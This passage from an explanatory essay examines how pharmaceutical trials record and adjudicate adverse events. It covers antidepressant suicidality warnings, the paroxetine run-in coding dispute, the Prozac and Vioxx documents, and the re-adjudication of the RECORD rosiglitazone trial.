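If selective reporting were the whole explanation, the excess should be larger for suicidal thoughts, which depend on what a patient says, than for overdoses and other acts, which are harder to miss. But *Suicidality and Risk of Suicide* (Meyer, Salzman and colleagues, 2010) notes that the FDA found about the same ratio for thoughts as for behavior. In the citalopram trials, acts were somewhat more common on the drug and thoughts more common on placebo, the reverse of what selective reporting would produce. In Mosholder's analysis, the ratio for serious events was also as high as the ratio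 for all events. Selective reporting may have added some cases, but it doesn't easily account for the hospitalizations.

The depression questionnaires are a better argument for the skeptics. Each had an item on suicidal thoughts, and the trial staff asked every patient about it at scheduled visits. Hammad found no difference between drug and placebo on these items, either in how many patients got worse or in how many developed suicidal thoughts after having none at the start. More patients changed on these items than had suicidal events, so small numbers do not explain the lack of a difference.

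In *Duty to Warn* (2020), American and Australian researchers defended the boxed warning against this argument. They cited GSK's pediatric paroxetine trials, where 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo had suicide-related events, but the questionnaire items showed no difference between the groups. They also cited a study of recorded interviews with adults in antidepressant trials, which found that interviewers asked too few adequate follow-up questions in 81% of the interviews. Laughren himself said the scales had not been very helpful for this purpose.

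The paroxetine example is a little circular, because we have to assume that the event reports are right before it can show that the questionnaire items are insensitive. Still, a patient who overdoses between visits and leaves the trial may never answer the next questionnaire, and a vague item that staff ask about badly is likely to miss a difference of two or three patients in a hundred. The scales are stronger evidence against a general increase in suicidal thinking than against an increase in suicidal acts.

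The event data also had gaps. Judith O'Fallon, a biostatistician on the committee, asked about patients who attempted suicide after leaving a trial, when nobody was recording events. Hammad had no data on patients lost to follow-up. He had found a larger difference between drug and placebo among patients who left early, which eased his worry but didn't answer her question. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, acknowledged that it had not systematically collected events after patients finished its studies.

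Counting some of the missing events might have favored the drugs. In the European citalopram trial, Mosholder found that six patients on placebo and two on citalopram had psychiatric hospitalizations that nobody had counted, because the records didn't specifically mention suicidality. He proposed repeating the whole analysis with psychiatric hospitalization as the outcome, since it is easy to identify and doesn't depend on judging intent.

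### The boxed warning

On 14 September 2004, the advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent type on an FDA drug label. They wanted it on every antidepressant, including those never tested in children, because the data couldn't rule out the risk for any single drug. They did not want the drugs banned for children, since some patients might benefit.

The FDA ordered the warning that October. Its text, given in Psychiatric News' *Text of Black-Box Warning*, put the average risk of suicidal thinking or behavior at 4% on the drugs, "twice the placebo risk of 2%", and reported that no suicides occurred.

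The boxed warning's figures for suicidal events, 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo, seem to include events whose intent the experts couldn't determine. With TADS included, 89 of about 4,400 patients had definitely suicidal events, or 2% overall, which is too few to produce those figures. Adding the 31 unclear cases brings the total to about 2.7%, which fits. The doubling doesn't depend on the unclear cases, because the main analysis left them out and gave nearly the same ratio.

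The FDA soon softened the text. According to Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality*, the agency removed a statement that a causal role for the drugs "has been established" and specified that the increase came from short-term studies. Specifying short-term studies was accurate, since no trial had lasted more than 16 weeks. Removing the causal statement was cautious, since the result came from randomized trials, which are designed to establish causes, but doubts about how events were recorded gave the agency some grounds for it.

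### Adults and epilepsy drugs

The FDA next analyzed adult trials, 372 of them with 99,231 patients. Overall, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behavior were slightly lower on antidepressants than on placebo, with an odds ratio of 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02). But the average hid a difference between age groups, as Meyer and colleagues report:

| Age | Odds ratio, drug against placebo |
|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) |
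| 25 to 64 | About 1 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) |

A single figure for adults would have combined a probable harm in the youngest with a benefit in the oldest. In 2007, the FDA extended the boxed warning to patients aged 18 to 24, according to *Clinician compliance to recommendations regarding the risk of suicidality*.

The agency then pooled 199 trials of 11 epilepsy drugs. It found 142 suicidal events among 43,892 participants, about 0.3%, and a statistically significant excess among those taking the drugs. Suicidal thoughts made up 68% of the events. The FDA added a warning to the labels but did not make it a boxed warning, and neurologists and patient groups worried that even this might lead patients to stop taking medicine that prevented seizures.

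Because there were so few events, pooling the trials made it possible to detect a small excess that no single trial could have shown. It's less clear what a doctor should do about it, since most of the events were thoughts and the label "suicidality" doesn't distinguish a passing thought from an attempt. Meyer and colleagues, who included Kelly Posner of the Columbia group, recommended dropping the word for that reason. Like "emotional lability", "suicidality" groups different events together, although it at least indicates what kind of danger to look for.

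By 2010 the FDA also required trials of drugs that act on the brain to question patients before and during treatment, with a scale that fits the C-CASA categories.

### The evidence since 2004, and the warnings in 2026

Trials that asked everyone the same questions have shown smaller differences. In two duloxetine trials that also had a fluoxetine group, slightly under 1% of patients had suicide-related adverse events, whether they took a drug or placebo. An escitalopram trial reported such events in 11 of 155 patients on the drug and 9 of 157 on placebo. *Duty to Warn* found that two of those nine had already left the trial and were taking escitalopram, prescribed elsewhere, when the events happened. Without those two, the count is 11 against 7, a difference that could still easily be due to chance. These trials give some support to the view that uneven reporting enlarged the original signal,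 but they are too small to rule out an increase of one or two patients in a hundred.

The same researchers found a bigger problem in the later reports of TADS. The trial's main safety paper had reported suicidal events in 10 patients on fluoxetine and 3 on placebo during the 12 weeks of blinded treatment, a significant difference. A later paper on suicidal events covered all 36 weeks and reported 16 on fluoxetine and 12 on placebo, which was not a significant difference. Nine of the 12 patients counted in the placebo group were taking an SSRI at the time. Four had left the trial and got the drug elsewhere, and five had started medication after the placebo phase ended.

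Researchers normally count patients in the group to which they were assigned, because that protects the comparison of benefits. But if patients assigned to placebo later take the drug, this method can attribute the drug's side effects to the placebo. The TADS team also published a comparison that counted only events that occurred on the assigned treatment, in a note under a table. In that comparison, fluoxetine was significantly worse than placebo (p = 0.02).

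Critics of the boxed warning argue instead that it frightened patients away from treatment and so caused suicides. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two depressed patients who refused antidepressants and may have been at greater risk as a result, but two cases can't show that the warning had this effect. Suicides among American adolescents did rise in 2004, when the FDA's concerns were in the news, but they fell in 2005 and 2006 with the boxed warning in place. Because national trends have many causes, they can't settle the question for either side.

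The dispute continued in late 2026. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, George Dawson and Ronald Pies (2026) conclude that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase suicides in younger people. This doesn't contradict the 2004 result, which concerned suicidal thoughts and attempts in the first months of treatment. The trials behind that result had no suicides and were far too small to measure a change in the suicide rate.

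Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has decided that its antidepressant warnings were not clear enough. *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the MHRA, gave its view on the wording of the leaflets in antidepressant packs. On 15 October 2026 the MHRA (2026) announced new patient information, and pharmacies may stock a card about suicidal behavior before it appears in the packs. The measures apply to patients of all ages.

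In the United States, the Secretary of Health and Human Services told Congress that the boxed warning on SSRIs covers "suicidal, homicidal behavior", but Dawson and Pies point out that the American box doesn't mention homicide. Canada's warning has mentioned harm to others since 2004, according to *Drug Safety Warnings* (2026) from Mad in America, a long-standing critic of psychiatric drugs. Some trial evidence supports the Canadian wording, since agitation or hostility was also more common on antidepressants in the FDA's pediatric data (odds ratio 1.79, 1.16 to 2.76). But C-CASA has no category for aggression toward other people, so the 2004 relabelling could not show how many of those events were dangerous rather than just bad moods.

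## Labels for seriousness, cause and timing

Andrew Mosholder of the FDA distrusted the companies' "suicide attempt" label, so he relied instead on the events they had also marked as serious. Seriousness is one of several labels an event receives besides its preferred term. The investigator usually assigns these labels first, and the sponsor may add its own assessment or change the rules for counting.

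| Label | What it means | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | It killed or endangered the patient, or led to a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect | Without the label, nobody may write a narrative |
| Severe | It was intense, whatever its consequences | Tables often add mild and severe events together |
| Related | Someone thinks the drug caused it | Readers discount the "unrelated" ones |
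| Treatment-emergent | It began, or got worse, after treatment started and within a set period | Events outside the period go uncounted, or into the wrong group |
| Expected from the disease | It is a known feature of the patient's illness | Staff may not record it as an adverse event at all |

### Serious and severe

A blinding headache that passes by evening is severe but not serious, while a mild heart attack is serious because the patient goes to hospital. Severity describes how bad the patient felt. Regulators care more about seriousness, because they want to hear quickly about serious events that a drug may have caused.

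Study 329, the trial of paroxetine in depressed teenagers, defined a serious event as one that led to hospitalization, involved a suicidal gesture, or was serious in the treating doctor's opinion. By that definition 11 patients had serious events on paroxetine, 5 on imipramine and 2 on placebo. The last criterion makes the label partly a matter of opinion, and Le Noury and colleagues didn't try to redo it. They used the severity ratings instead:

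| Events in Study 329 | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Rated severe | 70 | 50 | 26 |
| Rated severe, psychiatric | 32 | 4 | 6 |

Imipramine looks harsher than paroxetine when all adverse events are counted, with 5.8 per patient against 5.2, but paroxetine patients had more events rated severe, with 0.75 per patient against 0.5. The gap between paroxetine and placebo is also wider for severe events. Paroxetine patients had 1.4 times as many events as placebo patients, 2.5 times as many severe events and 5 times as many severe psychiatric events. Patients on imipramine had many heart and circulation problems, but investigators rated only 3 of them severe.

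More than twice as many patients on imipramine as on paroxetine left the trial because of adverse events, but severity may not fully explain the difference. Some who left may have felt fine, since the trial's rules required doctors to cut the dose for patients with worrying heart readings or withdraw them.

### Related to the drug

The investigators in Study 329 also rated each event on a five-step scale from "unrelated" to "related". Most of the time they didn't know what the patient was taking, so they had to guess whether the drug had caused the event.

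Keller's 2001 article on the trial reported that 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine had serious events, and that the treating investigator considered only one of the events related to the drug. In the placebo group, 2 of 87 patients had serious events. At that rate, about 2 of the patients on paroxetine would have had them anyway, which suggests that the drug caused serious events in about nine patients. A reader of the article could easily conclude that it had caused only one event. The numbers are small and the estimate is rough, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.02).

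A depressed teenager who becomes suicidal looks much the same whether the cause is the illness or the drug, and a doctor who sees one or two such patients cannot tell that there is an excess. For that reason, I don't think the investigators were necessarily careless. The mistake was to report their judgments about cause as if they could correct the comparison between treatment groups.

Investigators could also wrongly blame the treatment. One, who knew that a patient was on placebo, rated a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment had failed to help. This confused a lack of benefit with a harmful effect. Le Noury and colleagues published the ratings but didn't analyze them, partly because doctors had sometimes broken the blind before judging the cause.

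This shows that the ratings were too unreliable to justify dismissing a difference between the groups. The investigators made the ratings themselves, and none of this shows that the company influenced them.

Judgments of cause are more useful when there is no comparison group, as in reports on marketed drugs. If a rash appears with the first dose, clears when the patient stops and returns with the next dose, a doctor has good reason to blame the drug. Doctors can seldom test the cause of suicidal behavior this clearly.

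Company staff can also overrule the investigator. Healy's *Kafka's Castle* quotes court testimony about an eight-year-old boy in a trial of Pfizer's antidepressant Zoloft. After 36 days on the drug, he cut his feet with a razor blade and tied a tie around his neck. The investigator blamed the drug. Wilma Harrison, a psychiatrist who testified for Pfizer, had never met the boy and blamed depression, citing his family history and his enrollment in a depression trial. But according to Healy, the records listed him as having an obsessional disorder, and the trial was testing how well children tolerated doses of up to 200 mg.

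Healy, who reanalysed Study 329 and has worked as an expert for plaintiffs, chose the passages, but the exchange he quotes doesn't depend much on his interpretation. Harrison may have been right about the cause, since family history does raise the risk, but neither she nor the investigator had any way to know.

### Expected from the disease

If a trial recorded every symptom of the patients' illness as a possible side effect, those symptoms would fill its adverse event tables. In cancer trials, for example, sponsors commonly agree with regulators to count tumor growth as a measure of whether the drug works, not as an adverse event. This is sensible as long as somebody still compares tumor growth between the two groups.

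In a depression trial, the same exemption can keep suicidal thoughts caused by the drug from being recorded as adverse events. Healy quotes John Heiligenstein, a physician at Eli Lilly, who testified in a lawsuit that "Suicidal ideation is not an adverse event", because it is "a component of the illness". Heiligenstein and his colleague Charles Beasley had sorted the suicidal events in trials of Prozac for an article that found no added risk. Both testified that they had never seen a case in which they believed the drug was the cause.

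Healy objects that under this rule no case could count against the drug, since only depressed people entered the trials. He also points out that insomnia and fatigue are features of depression, and that Prozac can cause both. He argues that it is better to count every suicidal event and compare the rates on Prozac with those on placebo or other drugs. That seems right to me, because if depression is the whole explanation, suicidal events should be about as common without the drug.

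According to Healy, the two physicians also used a third category, "suicidal gestures", which the article left out. He reports that Catherine Mesner, a Lilly employee, testified that the sorting reclassified nine out of ten European cases as not significant. Healy accepts that some of these decisions may have been correct. How much they distorted the result depends on whether the physicians knew which patients had taken Prozac, since blind sorting would have removed cases from the Prozac and comparison groups at similar rates.

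Study 329's protocol had a milder version of the exemption. It counted a significant worsening of the disease as an adverse event only if staff had not already recorded it under the measures of the drug's benefit. One of those measures was the depression scale, which included an item on suicidal thoughts. An investigator could therefore have recorded a teenager's new suicidal thoughts as a point or two on the scale and left them off the adverse event page without breaking the protocol.

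### When the counting starts and stops

Treatment-emergent events are problems that begin or get worse after the first dose. This definition excludes earlier complaints that haven't worsened, which the drug can't have caused. Choosing when to stop counting events is harder, because withdrawal symptoms begin only when the patient cuts down or stops the drug.

The company's report on Study 329 had no separate analysis of the taper, so Le Noury and colleagues made one:

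| During the taper | Paroxetine (19 patients) | Imipramine (32) | Placebo (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 47 | 50 | 10 |
| Rated severe | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Psychiatric | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Psychiatric and severe | 8 | 0 | 1 |

These are very few patients, and those who tapered weren't a random sample of their groups. Still, eight severe psychiatric events among 19 teenagers in a week or two is a lot, and it fits what doctors know about paroxetine withdrawal.

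### Suicidal acts before randomization

Analysts can also start counting adverse events too early. Many antidepressant trials begin with a run-in, or washout, during which patients come off their old medicines before the sponsor randomly assigns them to a group. A suicide attempt during the run-in is therefore not evidence about the drug or the placebo, and analysts should leave it out.

When SmithKline Beecham applied for approval of paroxetine in adults in 1989, it counted such events in the placebo group instead of leaving them out. *Dolin v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation, et al* (2017), an opinion from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes the error. Wendy Dolin brought the suit against GSK after her husband Stewart, a 57-year-old lawyer, killed himself in 2010 while taking generic paroxetine.

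| | Paroxetine (2,963 patients) | Placebo, as reported (554) | Placebo, without the run-in (554) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 5 (0.17%) | 2 (0.36%) | 0 |
| Suicide attempts | 42 (1.4%) | 3 (0.54%) | 1 (0.18%) |

The reported suicide rate was about half as high on paroxetine as on placebo. Excluding the run-in leaves five suicides on paroxetine and none on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance because the paroxetine group was five times as large. Suicide attempts changed more. Removing two run-in attempts from the placebo count raises the ratio of attempt rates from 2.6 to almost 8 and lowers the p-value from about 0.10 to about 0.01 by Fisher's exact test. Misplacing two events in a database of 3,517 patients was therefore enough to make a statistically significant difference look like chance.

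The ratio of 8 comes from a database that included uncontrolled studies, so many of the patients on paroxetine had no matching placebo group. They may have differed from the placebo patients or taken the drug for longer. GSK's later analysis of placebo-controlled trials is better evidence. *Glaxo Attracts Questions Over Data in Paxil Studies* (Mundy and Whalen, 2008) reported that the company told doctors in 2006 that suicidal behavior was 6.7 times as common on paroxetine as on placebo among depressed adults. The near-equal adult figures that GSK gave the European regulator in 2003 also covered other conditions and included suicidal thoughts as well as acts.

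Mundy and Whalen cite a 2006 court document in which GSK admitted that five of six "attempted suicide" events in the placebo group happened before the studies began. That count differs from the court's three, but both leave one real attempt. Jean-Pierre Garnier, then GSK's chief executive, testified the same year that the original data shouldn't have included some of the placebo patients.

Why it happened is disputed. Joseph Glenmullen, a Harvard psychiatry instructor hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers, wrote that GSK knew of the risk and hid it. Senator Charles Grassley raised this accusation with GSK in a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2008). GSK replied that it had given the FDA numerous reports over the years and had raised potential risks as soon as it knew of them. It called Glenmullen's report "unscientific and misleading".

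The mistake could have been innocent. In many trials patients take placebo pills during the run-in, so a clerk could list an attempt as having occurred "on placebo" and be literally correct. That is harder to believe here because the court described the washout in these trials as a time without any medication. The original table also seems to have had a footnote. According to the trial transcript published by Wisner Baum (2017), the widow's law firm, GSK's lawyer objected when the other side displayed the figures without their asterisk. If the footnote identified the run-in events, the company hadn't concealed them, although the percentages were still wrong.

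The FDA may also have had this information. *Critical Documents*, an online archive of litigation exhibits, lists a document on the run-in coding for paroxetine dated 19 June 1991. Wisner Baum's *Plaintiff's Statement of Genuine Issues of Material Fact* gives the same date for the safety review in which the FDA's Martin Brecher found "no signal" of added suicide risk in the data. If they are the same document, Brecher had the dates of the events and didn't act on them. Brecher, whom the court's opinion mistakenly places at GSK, later accepted that counting run-in events against placebo is improper. The archive has a similar entry for sertraline (Zoloft) from January 1991, so the practice wasn't confined to one company.

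GSK's conduct after 1991 looks worse. According to *GSK's Negligence Caused Stewart Dolin's Death*, a timeline by the plaintiff's lawyers at Wisner Baum, GSK asked the FDA in December 1999 about a "hypothetical" patient who killed himself during a run-in, and the agency said not to count him. GSK corrected its figures for suicide attempts in April 2002. The lawyers selected these items to win a case, but if the dates are right, somebody at the company understood the problem more than two years before reporting it. That would be evidence of delay, though it wouldn't show what anyone intended in 1989.

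No court has settled whether the run-in events were put in the wrong column on purpose, and neither the verdict nor its reversal in the widow's case depended on the answer. The judge refused to let her claim negligence with intent to injure, so the jury considered ordinary negligence and awarded her $3 million. ABA Journal's *7th Circuit tosses $3M verdict in suit blaming antidepressant labeling* reports that an appeals court overturned the award because the FDA had dictated the label's wording.

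### "New medical history" in the HPV vaccine trials

Merck's trials of Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, drew similar criticism over categories. Staff collected ordinary adverse events for about two weeks after each injection. They recorded most later non-serious complaints as "new medical history". Medical history normally means what happened to a patient before a trial.

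The journalist Frederik Joelving reported in Slate in 2017 that these entries didn't record how severe the problem was or how long it lasted. He also reported that in 2014, while assessing a newer version of the vaccine, experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had called the method unconventional and suboptimal and thought it left some uncertainty about safety, but the agency still recommended approval. In a separate review in November 2015, the EMA concluded that the evidence didn't support a link between HPV vaccines and two of the disorders that worried patients, a chronic pain syndrome and one that makes the heart race on standing.

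Merck's best defense is in Gardasil's US label, which reports the later conditions. New conditions that might indicate an autoimmune disease appeared in 245 of 10,706 girls and women who received the vaccine (2.3%) and in 218 of 9,412 in the comparison groups (2.3%). The same recording rule applied to the vaccine and comparison groups, so it is unlikely to have hidden a difference between them.

The category could still have blurred a real difference. A syndrome of fatigue, dizziness and pain could easily be split up, because each symptom was recorded as a separate one-line entry with no severity. Most of the comparison group received an injection containing the vaccine's aluminum ingredient instead of saline, so any harm from the aluminum would appear in both groups. The category therefore made the trials worse at finding a vague, slow illness, but it isn't evidence that such an illness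 existed or that Merck chose the category to hide one.

### The Lilly messages of 1990

In the disputes over cause and timing, outsiders could usually find the doctor's description somewhere in the record, but Eli Lilly is accused of wanting the description itself changed.

In February 1990 the Harvard psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues published cases of patients who had become intensely suicidal on Prozac. That November, Claude Bouchy, who ran Lilly's German business, exchanged messages with Leigh Thompson at headquarters about the coding of suicides. The Pharma Letter's *Lilly under fire for Prozac "suicide cover-up," newspaper charges* (2000) summarizes a Boston Globe report on the company's documents. According to the Globe, executives pressed Lilly scientists to alter records of doctors' experiences with the drug, replacing suicide attempts with "overdose" and suicidal thoughts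 with "depression".

The second substitution would do more damage. An overdose is still recorded as a dangerous event, and the word search that the FDA ordered from companies in 2003 included the fragment "overdos". A suicidal thought coded as "depression" in a trial of depressed patients looks like part of their illness, and that search would probably have missed it. If someone had changed the doctor's own words as well as the preferred term, no later recoding could have recovered the event. In Study 329, by contrast, the investigators' words were kept alongside the term "emotional lability".

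Both substitutions made the word "suicide" rarer in the data just when regulators had begun to ask about it. Lilly may not have intended this. Doctors often don't know whether an overdose was deliberate, and a company might want a neutral word for it until they do. Lilly's physicians also seem to have believed that suicidal thoughts were part of the disease. But a neutral word is wrong when the doctor has already written "suicide attempt".

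Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist who testified against Lilly, goes further. He writes on the website of PsychRights, a group that campaigns against forced psychiatric treatment, that the memos show the company "consciously hid" suicidal acts from the FDA, and that an employee expresses shame about it in one of them. The memos show that managers discussed how to record suicides, and if an employee did express shame, at least one person there thought the practice was wrong. But the memos don't establish how many records anyone changed, or whether the changed versions reached the FDA.

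In a memo published by Wisner Baum, an FDA reviewer also objected that year that Lilly had left 76 of 97 cases out of its analysis of suicidality because they came from studies without a control group. Leaving them out of a comparison with placebo was defensible, but the reviewer said Lilly should at least have calculated their rate and compared it with the 0.6% found in the controlled studies (21 cases among 3,333 patients). David Graham, the FDA safety reviewer who had first pointed out the exclusions, later said there were so many that he "felt a problem couldn't be ruled out", according to California Healthline's *Eli Lilly Made Public Documents on Link Between Prozac, Suicide Risk*.

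The argument over Lilly's documents revived on 1 January 2005, when the *BMJ* reported that an anonymous source had sent it confidential company papers. The journal said the papers had gone "missing" during a 1994 lawsuit over a man who had shot his co-workers while taking Prozac. Lilly replied within days, in *Lilly Says No New Information In Alleged “Missing” Documents*, that the papers contained nothing new and that the information in them had already been given to regulators or the courts or published in medical journals.

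Lilly was right that the papers hadn't gone missing. The journal investigated, found that the company had disclosed all of its documents during the lawsuit, and apologized. Eli Lilly (2005) reprinted the full correction under a headline about the journal's "Apology and Retraction". In the correction, the journal withdraws the statement about missing documents, corrects a description of Breggin's role in the case, and accepts that Lilly acted properly in disclosing the papers "in these claims", meaning the lawsuits. The correction doesn't cover how Lilly recorded suicide attempts, so it isn't evidence for or against the Globe's report.

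The journal's apology did not settle whether Lilly had given the FDA all the information at the right time. HealthDay's *British Medical Journal Retracts Part of Its Prozac Story* reports that the journal's acting editor, Kamran Abbasi, told reporters this was a question for the FDA, and that the journal had sent the agency the documents and was waiting for a response.

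## Committees that decide what counts as a heart attack

Lilly's own physicians sorted the suicidal events in the company's Prozac trials. In large trials of heart and diabetes drugs, sponsors usually give that job to a committee of outside doctors. The committee reads the records of each death and each suspected heart attack or stroke, normally without knowing which treatment the patient got, and decides whether the event meets the trial's definition. Researchers call this adjudication. In stroke trials, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, the committee's decision usually replaces the site doctor's in all later analyses.

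Outside judges remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the people who decide which cases the judges see and what goes into the files often work for the sponsor or a company it has hired.

### From chest pain to a ruling

Suppose a man in a trial goes to the hospital with chest pain, and a blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. One cardiologist might call this a small heart attack, while another might call it angina, in which the heart runs short of blood but the muscle survives.

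The committee uses a written definition to decide what counts as a heart attack, and small details in that definition change the count. RECORD, a trial of GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), originally counted a heart attack only if the patient had been admitted to the hospital. In *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) also applied a newer FDA definition without that condition. Using the same records, they counted 151 heart attacks instead of 137, and 123 strokes instead of 119.

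Before the committee can apply any definition, someone has to refer the case. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* describes a fairly thorough system. Site doctors reported suspected events, staff searched the trial databases for certain MedDRA preferred terms, and monitors and committee members could flag anything the others had missed. Coding still matters because the database search relies on preferred terms. If a coder files the man's heart attack under a term for chest pain and that term isn't on the search list, the committee may never see his case.

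Some trials send the committee far fewer events. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* describes a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks. The plan is to send the committee only selected suspected events, because the organizers consider the country's health registries good enough for the rest.

Next, staff assemble a file of test results, heart tracings and hospital letters. In RECORD, a contract research company, Quintiles, checked the data and prepared the files. A contractor had more influence in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, a study of a leukemia drug, where the firm ACI Clinical wrote the committee's rules and appointed its five members. The members saw only what was already in the trial's database, so they couldn't check the hospital records when they were unsure.

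Staff also remove anything that would reveal the treatment. This is difficult because a hospital letter may mention the drug, its side effects or a dose change on every page. According to the Danish plan, the committee members are officially blinded but could work out the patient's group from the medical record in most cases.

Two doctors usually read each file separately. In RECORD, the group settled disagreements by consensus. In the aspirin trial described in *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the two reviewers discuss the case and the chair decides if they still can't agree, which gives one person a lot of influence over the hard cases. The FDA's Columbia project avoided this by rotating its raters.

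### Cases the committee never sees

A committee can't correct for site doctors referring a larger share of heart attacks from one group than from the other. In a hypothetical trial of a harmless drug, 200 of the 5,000 patients in each group have heart attacks. The site doctors refer 95% of the cases in the comparison group but only 75% of those in the new drug group, so the committee receives 190 cases from the first and 150 from the second. Even if it judges every case correctly, the trial will show 21% fewer heart attacks on the new drug, with a p-value of about 0.03.

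In an open-label trial, where everyone knows who is taking which drug, even an honest doctor who believes that the new drug protects the heart may be quicker to blame chest pain on indigestion when the patient is taking that drug.

Referral can also limit which mistakes a committee can fix. If staff send it only the events that site doctors called heart attacks, it can reject the false ones but can't find those the doctors missed. The FDA avoided this in 2004 by also sending the Columbia raters events that no company had called suicidal.

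### ADVANTAGE: a death of "unknown" cause

In the ADVANTAGE trial, Merck's staff argued over how to classify a death. The trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, in people with osteoarthritis. According to MM+M, a trade magazine for drug marketers, 600 investigators gave 2,785 patients Vioxx and 2,772 naproxen for three months. The magazine was summarizing a report based on Merck's internal documents. According to one of those documents, the trial was meant to "accelerate uptake of VIOXX" among important doctors.

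A trial with that design has about nine patients per doctor. Hardly any of the doctors would have seen even one heart attack, so only Merck, which had the data from every patient, could have noticed a pattern.

A 73-year-old woman died in a trial of Merck's drug Vioxx. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* summarizes a 2005 New York Times report on the company's emails about her. Alise Reicin, a vice president for clinical research, repeatedly asked a fellow Merck scientist to revise his position on the death "so that we don't raise concerns." Merck later gave the cause as "unknown" in reports to the FDA and in a 2003 paper. Edward Scolnick, Merck's senior scientist at the time, wrote in another email that the trial had "put us in a terrible situation".

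It can be honest to rule a cause of death "unknown", as the doctors who re-examined RECORD did for 120 of 314 deaths. Reicin may also have had medical doubts, but the quoted part of her email is about how the label would look, which a committee should never consider.

So few people have heart attacks in a three-month trial that how one event is labeled can matter. In a hypothetical trial, five heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen would give a p-value of about 0.06. A sixth on Vioxx would lower it to about 0.03.

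Merck issued a statement disputing many points in the report on the trial's marketing purpose, a separate complaint from the one about the woman's death. Vioxx had been off the market since September 2004 because of safety concerns when the newspaper published the emails.

### RECORD: the same cases judged twice

GSK ran the RECORD trial to show that rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. The trial enrolled 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Rosiglitazone was added for 2,220 of them and the other older drug for 2,227, and researchers followed them for about five and a half years. Patients and their doctors knew which drug had been added, but the committee that judged the events did not.

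In 2007 Steve Nissen and a colleague pooled data from short trials and found more heart attacks on rosiglitazone. The RECORD trial didn't show a clear increase, but an FDA reviewer who examined its records reported in 2010 that staff had mishandled some cases. The agency's advisers worried that the trial had found so few events because sites had missed them or staff hadn't processed them properly. That year rosiglitazone came off the market in Europe, and the FDA severely restricted its use in the United States.

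The FDA also made GSK pay the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university group that runs trials, for a second ruling on every death, heart attack and stroke. A computer program scanned the trial's database for possible events, and Duke's staff read the case report forms, including the doctors' free-text comments. Duke found 2,911 suspected events and set aside 701 that were duplicates or clearly not events. Blinded physicians judged the rest. They confirmed 137 of the 1,474 suspected heart attacks.

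The table shows how many patients had each outcome, with the rosiglitazone group first. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and a ratio above 1 means they occurred faster on rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original committee | Hazard ratio | Duke committee | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
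| Death, cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Any of these | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The Duke committee counted 11 heart attacks that the original committee hadn't, 5 in the rosiglitazone group and 6 in the comparison group, and rejected 3 that the original committee had counted. The original process had evidently missed some cases, as the reviewer said, but they were split almost evenly between the two groups.

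The committees disagreed much more about why people died. They gave the same cause for 199 of the 251 deaths that both reviewed (79%). In 17 cases the original committee had blamed cancer, but Duke's physicians chose "unknown" because nobody had recorded anything about the patient for a long time before the death. The trial's rules counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular, so these 17 were added to the cardiovascular total. Of the 314 deaths that Duke examined, 77 had a confirmed cardiovascular cause and 120 had an unknown cause. Most of the deaths counted as cardiovascular are therefore unexplained, which would make any real effect on the heart harder to detect.

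Duke's physicians thought they had enough information to rule confidently on 94% of the strokes and 78% of the heart attacks, but on only 45% of the deaths. An attempt to trace patients who had dropped out added only 328 patient-years of follow-up to the existing total of more than 25,000, partly because many sites had disbanded their research teams.

The re-adjudication wasn't completely independent of the first. GSK paid for it, and Kenneth Mahaffey, who co-led it, had received research grants and consulting fees from the company. Michel Komajda, who had chaired the original committee, co-wrote the paper comparing the two adjudications. These ties matter less because the Duke physicians worked blind and nobody changed a ruling after seeing the results.

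The more serious limit is that Duke could only search records the sites had made. Its physicians were blinded, but the site doctors hadn't been, and Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove any bias this caused. A heart attack that a site never recorded would still be missing. So the second ruling is good evidence that neither the original committee nor the contractor biased the result, but weak evidence about what happened at the sites. It also leaves the main question open, because the result for heart attacks is compatible with anything between a 20% reduction and a 59% increase.

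Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, predicted that the new result wouldn't satisfy rosiglitazone's critics. The FDA was persuaded enough to remove some of the restrictions on the drug after an advisory meeting on 5 and 6 June 2013.

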